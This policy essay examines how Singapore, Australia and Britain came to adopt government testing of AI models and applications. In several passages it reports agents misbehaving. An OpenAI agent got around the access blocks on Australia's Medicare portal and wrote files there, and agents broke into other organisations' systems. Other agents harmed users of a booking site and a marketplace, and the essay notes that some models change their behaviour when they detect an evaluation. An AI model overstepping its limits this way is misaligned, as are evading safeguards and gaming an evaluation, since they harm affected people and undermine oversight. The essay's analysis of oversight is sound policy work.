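IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the pilot's test results. They wanted to know how deployers judged the risks, how testers designed their tests and what both had learned. An alarming score therefore could not have persuaded Singapore's officials to act, and they cannot have decided to run the pilot because of its findings. The case offers no direct evidence that officials trust local results more than prestigious ones, though experiments can address that question. It does show that tests of real applications gave officials something they could quickly turn into guidance.

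IMDA published the findings in May 2025 along with a draft "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models. The Straits Times reported that the kit's guidelines are voluntary and draw on the pilot. The draft covered the risks of invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. IMDA published a fuller version in January 2026.

In July 2025 the pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Siew (2025), in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*, reported that it would also cover AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the model will read. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. If that total includes the pilot's 17, as the 13 new case studies suggest, the programme added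 only about one application a month.

Singapore also began to accredit testing firms. Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers just run public benchmarks or stock attacks against a client's system (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). In October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of test in which a firm has shown competence. The foundation warns in *AI Tester Accreditation* that it does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe.

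On the same day, IMDA launched a second starter kit, for AI agents. In it, IMDA advises companies to check whether an agent finished its task, which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it kept within its permissions, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. The government is also trying to spread its methods abroad. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on AI Verify, the starter kit and the sandbox, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

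Singapore has therefore funded and staffed a testing programme that companies join voluntarily. None of these measures requires a company to have its application tested or to use the starter kits, though banks and hospitals must still obey the ordinary rules of their industries.

### Investment and frontier dangers

Singapore may be a special case, because its government has an unusually strong commercial reason to promote tests of applications. IMDA describes itself as an economic developer as well as a regulator. One of the pilot's stated aims was to lay the foundations for a market for assurance, and a testing firm that wants accreditation must commit to doing business in Singapore. In The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026), Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, compares the country's hopes for AI with its success as a financial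 centre, where foreign companies can operate with confidence. A small state that wants to attract companies has good reason to offer tests that reassure their customers and to avoid obligations that might drive the companies away.

Tests of applications also leave out the dangers that most worry frontier researchers. Sending 27,000 hostile prompts to an airport chatbot does not show whether the model inside it could take over a company network. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, acknowledged in October 2026 that testing individual applications could not manage some risks, especially in cybersecurity. Singapore does not require developers to give it access to frontier models either. According to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, Josephine Teo, the digital minister, told parliament that access alone does not give a complete picture of the risks and that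 a rigid requirement could make companies less cooperative. Her second reason suggests that Singapore doubts how much it could demand of developers.

Supporters of local testing can accept that Singapore had a commercial motive. Its officials wanted companies and public bodies to use AI with confidence, and tests of real applications served that purpose, which is roughly how supporters expect governments to behave. But the motive limits the claim, because a government mainly concerned about an attack by a hostile state has less use for tests that improve a hospital chatbot.

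They can also reply that serious harm does not come only from a model's most dangerous abilities. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* gives two examples from 2026. An agent trying to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit without telling the seller. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would have caught neither failure. To catch them, testers would have to watch the agent use a real booking system or marketplace.

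Besides testing applications, Singapore evaluates models through its AI Safety Institute, and a new taskforce will report in the first half of 2027 on threats from frontier AI. Tan has called for countries to measure consistently whether models can assist with cyberattacks or biological research.

In the same reply to parliament, on 6 October 2026, Teo said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for essential services and other high-risk uses. These could include more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work, and stronger regulatory oversight. If they become binding, they will be Singapore's first step beyond voluntary guidance in this line of work. Teo cited the new risks of increasingly autonomous systems as the reason, and did not point to a result from the sandbox. Over the summer, agents from several American developers had broken into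 other organisations' computers.

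## The view that shocks and political openings decide

Some people think that proposals for testing sit in reports for years until something goes wrong in public or a shift in politics makes action attractive, and that governments then take them up. Singapore fits this view, since its digital minister spoke of stronger safeguards after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. Australia is the clearest national case. Its government proposed mandatory testing in 2024 and let the idea drop, then announced a stricter plan in November 2026, after an AI agent had broken into a government health website.

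### Three streams and a window

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the theory behind this view in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, to explain how governments make policy when people can see the same problem in more than one way. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace his idea to an older model of organisations as "organized anarchies", whose members are short of time, unsure what they want, and keep coming and going. In Kingdon's multiple streams framework, three kinds of activity run side by side, largely independently of one another, instead of policymakers first identifying a problem and then looking for the best solution.

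In the problem stream, conditions compete for officials' attention. A worsening statistic, a focusing event or feedback from an existing programme can turn a condition that people put up with into a problem the government has to deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work on possible solutions, mostly out of public view. Ideas tend to survive if they look technically feasible and affordable and fit the values of the people who would have to accept them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the pressure of interest groups and the make-up of the government.

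A policy window opens when someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, energy and money in a proposal and connect it to a problem officials already care about. For example, a campaigner who has wanted compulsory audits of AI companies for years might present them as the answer to a recent hack. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, the window may close without any change in policy.

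Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied focusing events in the 1990s, using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as cases. He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, with the harm concentrated in a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time. This timing matters because it gives officials little chance to settle on an explanation in private before their critics offer another.

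Researchers often use the framework loosely. DeLeo and colleagues quote a review that found that scholars use the same terms but define them differently. An analyst who already knows the outcome can describe almost any decision as three streams meeting. A fairer test needs dated texts that show what a government intended before and after a shock, and Australia's government published several.

### Why the first opening achieved little

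*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied Kingdon's framework to US AI policy before ChatGPT. The study analysed 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government itself had chosen, and recorded the problems, solutions, statistics and events they mentioned. Most of the events and statistics concerned economic growth and rivalry with other countries, and few concerned social or ethical harm. Many of the documents endorsed ethical AI in general terms without proposing specific ways to achieve it.

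Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy did better than inequality because engineers can offer technical fixes for privacy, while a serious attempt to reduce inequality might clash with accepted American values. Individual agencies may also have interpreted the government's broad statements according to their own habits. The study suggests that a government can easily endorse a concern without adopting a measure to address it. It cannot show that a shock would have made the difference, because it does not compare these years with a period that followed a visible AI disaster.

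ChatGPT's release in late 2022 created a political opening without a disaster. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that this opening was too small for the measures safety advocates tried to pass. California's SB 1047 had failed, President Biden's executive order on AI safety was in danger, and the EU had used up much of its political goodwill on the AI Act. The exception was Britain, where a new Labour government mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

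Leicht, a researcher at the think tank KIRA, blamed the timing, because advocates were asking for rules against dangers that had mostly not appeared yet. Companies would feel the cost of such rules at once, while nobody could point to a benefit for years. Vivid warnings that did not soon come true would also make officials less likely to believe later ones. And the campaign left behind organised opponents who would be ready for the next fight.

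Leicht thought the advocates should have concentrated on building, funding and protecting AI safety institutes. The institutes attracted less opposition than binding rules, and their advice would carry weight once the risks were more concrete and another political opening came. Leicht acknowledged that the argument depends on danger growing fairly smoothly, with smaller accidents before large ones. If AI became catastrophic in a single jump, waiting for a better moment would be a mistake.

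California passed SB 53 within ten months of the article, so the opponents did not prevent a milder law. Australia is a fuller test of Leicht's advice because its government already had an institute before its own warning arrived.

### Australia before the breach

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry and science minister, opened a consultation on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. According to *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024), the fourth would have required organisations to test a high-risk system against measurable criteria before putting it on the market, and to monitor it afterwards. Others covered risk management, human oversight and people's right to challenge decisions made by AI. The government also published a voluntary standard that companies could follow straight away.

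Husic's paper went beyond everyday applications to discuss the loss of control over frontier systems and accidents involving AI agents, according to *Mandatory Guardrails*, an advocacy group's summary. Officials had therefore described the kind of danger seen in the Medicare portal breach, and proposed a duty to test, almost two years before it happened.

No law followed. By 2025 the Australian government favoured light regulation, which it hoped would raise productivity, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. For safety, its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relied largely on reviews of existing law in particular areas, such as healthcare and medical software, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The government did set up an AI Safety Institute, and in May 2026 it agreed a pact with Britain on AI security, which the British technology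 department (DSIT) announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026, when he announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. He promised a bill early in 2027. Large new data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, pay the full cost of their connections and use as little water as possible. Companies would not be able to train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would coordinate the work.

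The speech did not mention evaluating models or reporting incidents. Albanese said it was not the government's goal "to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". In the accompanying media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised consumer safety priorities in the coming weeks but did not say what they would be. An analysis published by Mondaq (2026) warned that the standards were "not a reboot" of the 2024 guardrails. In *Australia's AI complacency*, Shoebridge (2026) complained nine days after the speech that it had not addressed AI-driven hacking.

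Politics explains this pivot better than any accident does. AI companies wanted Australian land and electricity, and Albanese argued that the government should set its terms before they built, because it could not reopen the negotiations afterwards. His ban on social media for under-16s also gave him a precedent, and he said more than 20 countries had followed it or were doing so. An OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare website four weeks before the speech, but the government did not know about it, and OpenAI says it did not either.

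On 17 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the next text, *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), which announced a consultation on data centres and AI training. Most of the consultation concerned energy, water and local communities. But according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026), it also raised the possibility of minimum safety and security conditions for frontier developers that carry out large-scale training in Australia, including a duty to report certain incidents to the authorities. The government had therefore raised the idea of incident reporting a week before the public heard of the breach.

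### An agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending visited the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote to files on the system.

The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the website held aggregated data, not patients' medical histories or bank details (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Albanese warned that the agent might have affected three other government systems. These belong to the national health statistics institute, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South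 Wales, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

The delay in telling the government became as much of a grievance as the intrusion. OpenAI discovered the problem on 11 August while reviewing earlier evaluation work, according to Mynavi News. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September and did not mention it. On 10 September the company emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency told the national cyber security centre five days later, and Albanese's office heard only on the weekend of 19–20 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Albanese made the breach public from New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

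These dates make it very unlikely that the breach shaped the consultation paper, which came out before the Prime Minister's office knew about the breach. The breach fits Birkland's definition only if the disclosure, more than three months after the intrusion, counts as the event. Ministers learned of it a few days before the public did, so they had little time to prepare their own account.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese ordered an urgent review and said the incident would inform the AI standards legislation. But Maurice Chiodo, an Australian mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against hacking.

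### From a process rule to a regulator

Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, outlined the government's approach to the most powerful models on 8 October. According to the Russian-language report *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), he argued that voluntary codes tend to be too weak when companies are under competitive pressure, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. Under his approach, the state would set a standard for a company's safety process, and the company would be responsible for finding, testing, reporting and managing its own risks. Charlton compared this to workplace safety, banking supervision and parts of aviation safety. He gave no legal text or starting date.

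A process rule of this kind leaves much of the testing to the developer. Four days later a parliamentary committee on AI sent Albanese early advice that went further, and on 10 November the government announced a plan whose six obligations each reflected a recommendation in that letter, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Frontier AI companies would have to:

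- maintain security controls throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, reported that a new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties" and that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. Under one of them, agencies would consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Home Affairs separately ordered a stocktake of government computer systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that agents could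 exploit, iTnews reported.

The committee's final report followed within weeks, with 46 recommendations. It proposes embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). They would have much more access than evaluators who test a finished model through the interface that customers use. They could see which tests the company's staff ran, what the results were and whether anyone acted on them.

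Most frontier training happens outside Australia, and the committee suggests that companies training elsewhere could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then rely on access that even Britain's institute could not count on, according to the September reports. The committee also wants Australian agencies to get early access to models trained in the country, which gives the government another reason to attract such training.

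Another recommendation is meant to reduce companies' incentive to keep quiet about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators would not be able to impose penalties using the information companies must report about it, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. The November announcement does not mention this protection, though the government has accepted its own review's recommendation to explore something similar.

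### What the breach added

The decision to legislate, the timetable and the Office of AI all date from July, and the AI Safety Institute is older, so the disclosure of the breach cannot have caused any of them. The three dated sets of proposals show what changed afterwards.

| | 15 July: speech and media release | 17 September: consultation | 10 November: plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have safety duties | No specific duties for model developers | Possibly frontier developers that train in Australia | All frontier AI companies that operate in Australia |
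| Reporting incidents to the government | Not mentioned | Possible condition of training in Australia | Mandatory and rapid |
| Independent evaluation of models | Not mentioned | Not among the conditions that Mondaq describes | Mandatory |

The biggest change is in which companies would be covered. A condition on training in Australia would not have reached OpenAI's agent unless OpenAI had trained its models there, whereas a condition on operating in Australia would cover any frontier company with Australian customers. The breach made the narrower rule's weakness obvious, since an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere.

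Incident reporting went from a possible condition to a firm commitment, with an emphasis on speed that matches Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The regulator is also new. Albanese presented it as a response to the breach, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report in Daily Excelsior.

Some of the change between September and November, however, probably came from general alarm about AI. On the day Albanese disclosed the breach, Altman and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, warned the UN Security Council about AI. A week before the November plan, US midterm elections showed how strongly voters felt about data centres. Albanese cited them in support of his July argument that AI companies need a "social licence". He also faced a growing backlash against data centres at home.

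The September consultation paper offers a rough way to separate the effect of foreign incidents from that of a domestic one. OpenAI had disclosed in late July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Officials knew this when they wrote the paper, but still limited the possible safety conditions to developers training in Australia. The government proposed duties for every frontier company in the market seven weeks after it disclosed a much less damaging intrusion into an Australian system. Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor, but Medicare is a national symbol, and he had opened his July speech by calling it one of the "truest expressions of our society".

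The location of the harm therefore seems to have mattered more than its size. This gives some support to the idea that governments respond to evidence from their own setting, although the evidence here came from an accident rather than a safety test. Academic standing had less visible influence. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the September consultation called for mandatory assurance and incident reporting for high-risk agents, but only where companies trained or evaluated them in Australia or on Australian infrastructure. The government announced something broader. The academy behaved much as Kingdon would expect of a policy entrepreneur, using the same consultation to request A$200 million a year for supercomputing.

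### Timing and content

A sceptic could accept this account but object that shocks explain when a government acts, not what it does. A break-in at a statistics website could have led to better government security, a prosecution or a ban on certain agents. The Australian government did begin work on its own computer systems, but the police opened no criminal investigation and said they had received no formal report of a crime. The breach itself did not point to independent evaluation of frontier models. OpenAI found the intrusion by reviewing its own records, and an outside evaluator testing the model before release might well have missed it.

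Kingdon's defenders can reply that, in his framework, solutions come from the policy stream rather than from shocks, and a shock helps to determine which of them officials pick up. Australia had several available. The 2024 paper contained a duty to test, the institute could supply evaluators, and a parliamentary committee was already taking evidence. The breach also influenced the content of policy directly where it exposed a particular gap, as with late reporting and companies that train abroad. In Washington, too, officials took up testing before release after Claude Mythos alarmed them, and they turned to a testing body that already existed.

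The reply works, but it weakens the claim that shocks *decide*. If the choice of solution depends on what specialists, institutes and committees have prepared, we still need to know why they prepared independent evaluation and not something else. Leicht effectively concedes the same point when giving advice about institutions. An advocate who wants the next window to produce a particular kind of test has to do most of the work before it opens, and the framework offers little guidance on whether scientific reputation or local usefulness makes that work succeed.

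The 2024 guardrails are the more troubling evidence for advocates because they had a minister's support and a detailed paper, and still failed when the government's priorities changed. The new plan could fail too. As of early December 2026, Australia has enacted none of it and published no bill, and the committee's recommendations do not change the law. The government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, or said how much access an independent evaluator would get.

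The government expects to introduce the standards to parliament in 2027, by which time the shock of the disclosure will have faded. But the safety duties have an advantage that Husic's proposal lacked, because they are due to be included in the same legislation as the rules on data centres, electricity and copyright. Albanese promised those rules before he knew about the breach and has his own reasons to pass them.

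## The view that developers' consent decides

Some people think governments adopt the kinds of testing that AI developers will accept, while other kinds remain recommendations. They start from the fact that in most countries with a state testing body, its staff see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to show it to them. Australia's plan would oblige frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators test their models, but no public body there can require it yet.

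### Capture and cooperation

The critical version of this view concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to control it, or the officials who apply them, towards its own interests. This can happen without bribery, because companies know more about their products than officials do, employ many of the experts, and can offer officials their next job. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture as a few firms raced to dominate the market for language models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

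The peers also thought the government had become too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety, and called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated. If they were right, a government could run an ambitious testing programme and still serve the companies' interests, because its testers would be studying remote dangers while a few firms took over the market. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have since made loss of control look less remote.

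The practical version of this view is that outsiders can test a frontier model thoroughly only with its developer's help, because the model usually sits on the developer's computers. This would be true even without improper influence. At the shallowest level, testers type requests as a customer would. Deeper access might include a version without safeguards, the model's internal calculations or permission to train it further. Such access lets testers measure more accurately what the model can do, but it also makes the model easier to tamper with or steal, so developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about whom they let in. Testers also need information, such as the results of the developer's own tests. Although a law can require a company to give testers a login, it can't easily make the company's engineers helpful.

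Both versions fit Britain's decision to build a large testing body and leave it without legal powers, but the details of the case help to tell them apart.

### How the British institute got its access

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023 and made permanent that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Several leading developers promised the British government early or priority access to their models, but these promises were not legally binding. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The MPs considered this a breach of what the companies had agreed at Bletchley and wanted the next government to identify any that had refused access.

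Access then widened, and by August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail*. The institute also grew. According to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, the government gave it £240 million in 2025, and a year later it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff.

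Some of these staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. The column describes staff who privately worry about the safety of new systems and often want the government to intervene more. This suggests that the recruitment does not bring the industry's assumptions into government, although critics might think it does. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements.

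Developers that let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models get expert testing before criminals can try the same attacks. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with several of their models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. When models acted against real people during the institute's own tests in July 2026, Anthropic carried out a separate analysis of what had gone wrong, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

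The government renamed the institute in February 2025 and directed it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons rather than bias and freedom of speech. The institute's legal position stayed the same.

### The bill that did not come

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, but never introduced a bill, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

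By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for stricter rules, and the technology department replied that existing law already covered AI. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* quotes Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, blaming the companies for "lobbying governments to stall regulation". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which supports the manifesto promise, instead blames "competing priorities".

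Competing priorities are a plausible but incomplete explanation, because Parliament did find time for some AI legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, although they had not used the power by mid-October. A clause in a large criminal justice act takes much less parliamentary time than a separate bill on frontier models. It also probably upsets the companies less, since few would defend illegal images in public.

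Critics of the companies can also point to people who move between government and industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford's move shows how closely government and industry are connected, though it came too late to explain why the government failed to introduce a bill in 2024 or 2025.

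Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in 2026, and his government did not introduce a bill either. Narayan told Reuters in August that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. In September the government rejected a proposed legal power to switch off dangerous AI in an emergency. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

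Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of another Commons committee, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne's committee questioned senior officials three weeks later, and Byrne said afterwards that they had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

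### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The voluntary arrangements were already under strain before the autumn. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using them. In July Onwurah warned that Britain risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*.

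Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and it was the first Anthropic model that the British institute had not tested before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to the institute, although similar American organisations had access. The Cabinet Office replied that the company and the institute were still working closely together, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. The Indian Express reports that the institute, in a letter published that month, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

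Politico made the White House's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic public on 24 September. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since the model's release.

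When Narayan announced on 12 October that testing was under way, the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request did not cover Google. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models because of the government's conversations. It was unclear from his announcement whether the institute already had the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

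The dispute shows that the companies' consent may not be enough. Anthropic's reasons are unconfirmed, and it did not answer ITPro's questions about Mythos 5.1, so the decision may have been its own. But the reported request also covered OpenAI, which had let the institute test its most powerful model weeks before. If the reports are right, a developer willing to cooperate with British testers also needed its own government's permission. The request came the same month as the White House's accord with the companies on independent auditors, so Washington was not rejecting outside testing in general.

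### What the Commons committee proposed

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report praises the institute's work as "invaluable" and identifies ten gaps in the British system around it. The committee's main objection is that a voluntary system leaves developers free to release a new model without showing it to the institute first, to keep quiet about incidents, and to go ahead when the institute doubts that a model is safe.

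At the hearings, developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

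| Question | Present arrangements | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets to test a model before release? | The institute, if the developer agrees | Independent evaluators, with meaningful access to high-risk systems |
| Who checks a developer's safety claims? | The developer, with the institute's findings as advice | Independent verifiers, whom a regulator can require the developer to use |
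| What happens when a model changes? | The developer decides whether to seek new tests | A material change triggers a new assessment |
| Who hears about incidents? | Whomever the developer chooses to tell | The authorities, through mandatory reporting |
| Who can stop a release? | The developer | A regulator, which could also pause high-risk training and suspend services |

The committee would keep the institute separate from the new regulator. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The LabourList article had proposed making the institute the regulator. Under the committee's plan, developers could still talk frankly to testers who cannot fine them. But if the institute's findings can lead the regulator to block a release, companies may soon treat the two bodies as one.

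*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires outsiders to be able to see what an organisation does, and a competent body to be able to make it justify its conduct and to impose consequences. The present agreements give the institute a partial view of what developers do and neither of the other two powers, and the committee wants to fill these gaps. Rost also notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Legal access would not prevent this, though evaluators who could see inside the company might notice it more easily.

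The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, also calls for a new AI law, though its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and redress. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British law mostly applies once someone puts an AI system to use, and that regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop that release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a similar call for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

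The hardest problem for these proposals is that, as Byrne's committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain's leverage over these firms is its market, since Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models to British customers. A ban would work for a chatbot that a company wants to sell in Britain, but it would have had no effect on Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States could use. British computer networks could still have suffered if that model had escaped its developer's control or if someone had misused it.

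The committee therefore also wants international negotiations on access to models. It asks ministers to publish within three months their objectives for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. It insists that these talks not delay legislation at home.

### The defence of voluntary testing

Defenders of the voluntary model can argue that a country that cannot command foreign developers has to offer them something, and Britain offers skilled testers. Although the institute could not compel anyone, it came to test almost all the major Western models before release, according to Narayan. It used talks to regain the access it lost in September. A British statute would have subjected the companies to conflicting demands from two governments. An American company would then probably obey Washington and release its model later in Britain, or not at all.

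A statute could also reduce the quality of access. Developers now have reasons to share more than a law would specify, because the testers find weaknesses that the companies want to fix. A company compelled by law may provide only what the law requires, after its lawyers have reviewed every answer. The institute can also replace an outdated test within weeks, while a law that requires a particular test may remain in force long after models have learned to pass it.

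This defence is strongest on the depth of access and weakest on which models the testers get. A developer with a promising model and a tight schedule has the least reason to wait for outside testers, and that model may be the one that most needs testing. The Commons committee's proposals could address part of the defence, because a bill can require access and verification in general terms and let the institute choose the tests. The defenders' point about conflicting demands from two governments is harder to answer, and it also applies to Australia's plan.

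Ministers have a further reason for caution because the government relies on the companies' models to protect its computer systems. Officials used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems, and Narayan wants to extend this work, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The government also hopes to make Britain Europe's leading destination for AI investment. In a dispute with the developers, it could therefore lose security help and investment as well as test results.

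### Whether consent built the institute or blocked the law

Ministers, not the companies, set up the institute with public money, and its staff were at work in 2024 while some developers were still refusing to hand over models. Consent mattered at the next degree of adoption, where testing became a regular practice by agreement. The practical version of the view explains that part of the British case well. Access widened as the institute became more useful to the companies, and it shrank when at least one of them, or its government, withheld a model.

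The evidence that the companies blocked the law is weaker. Miotti's accusation of lobbying is credible but general, and Clifford was appointed too late to affect the promised bill's first two years. The companies' public position had also shifted, and by September 2026 the heads of the leading firms were asking for government help to regulate their systems, but ministers still did not produce a bill. If the companies' opposition had been the only obstacle, ministers should have moved faster. The sceptic can reply that asking for regulation in general is easy. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind appeared before Byrne's committee in October, Byrne saw "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed.

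Consent probably delayed the law less directly. Narayan held that the government would legislate if voluntary testing stopped working. As long as developers supplied most of their models, ministers could say it was working and put off the promised bill for more urgent business. This explanation doesn't require secret pressure from the companies, and it fits the "competing priorities" that LabourList blamed. It also means that the institute's earlier success was one reason it had no powers when access failed.

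The access dispute tested Narayan's position, and the government first responded by negotiating with Washington. Narayan also announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government was already preparing, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. The amendments would not give the institute a right to test models. Neal Swaelens, the head of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the amendments' effect would depend on which organisations they cover and how they define an incident.

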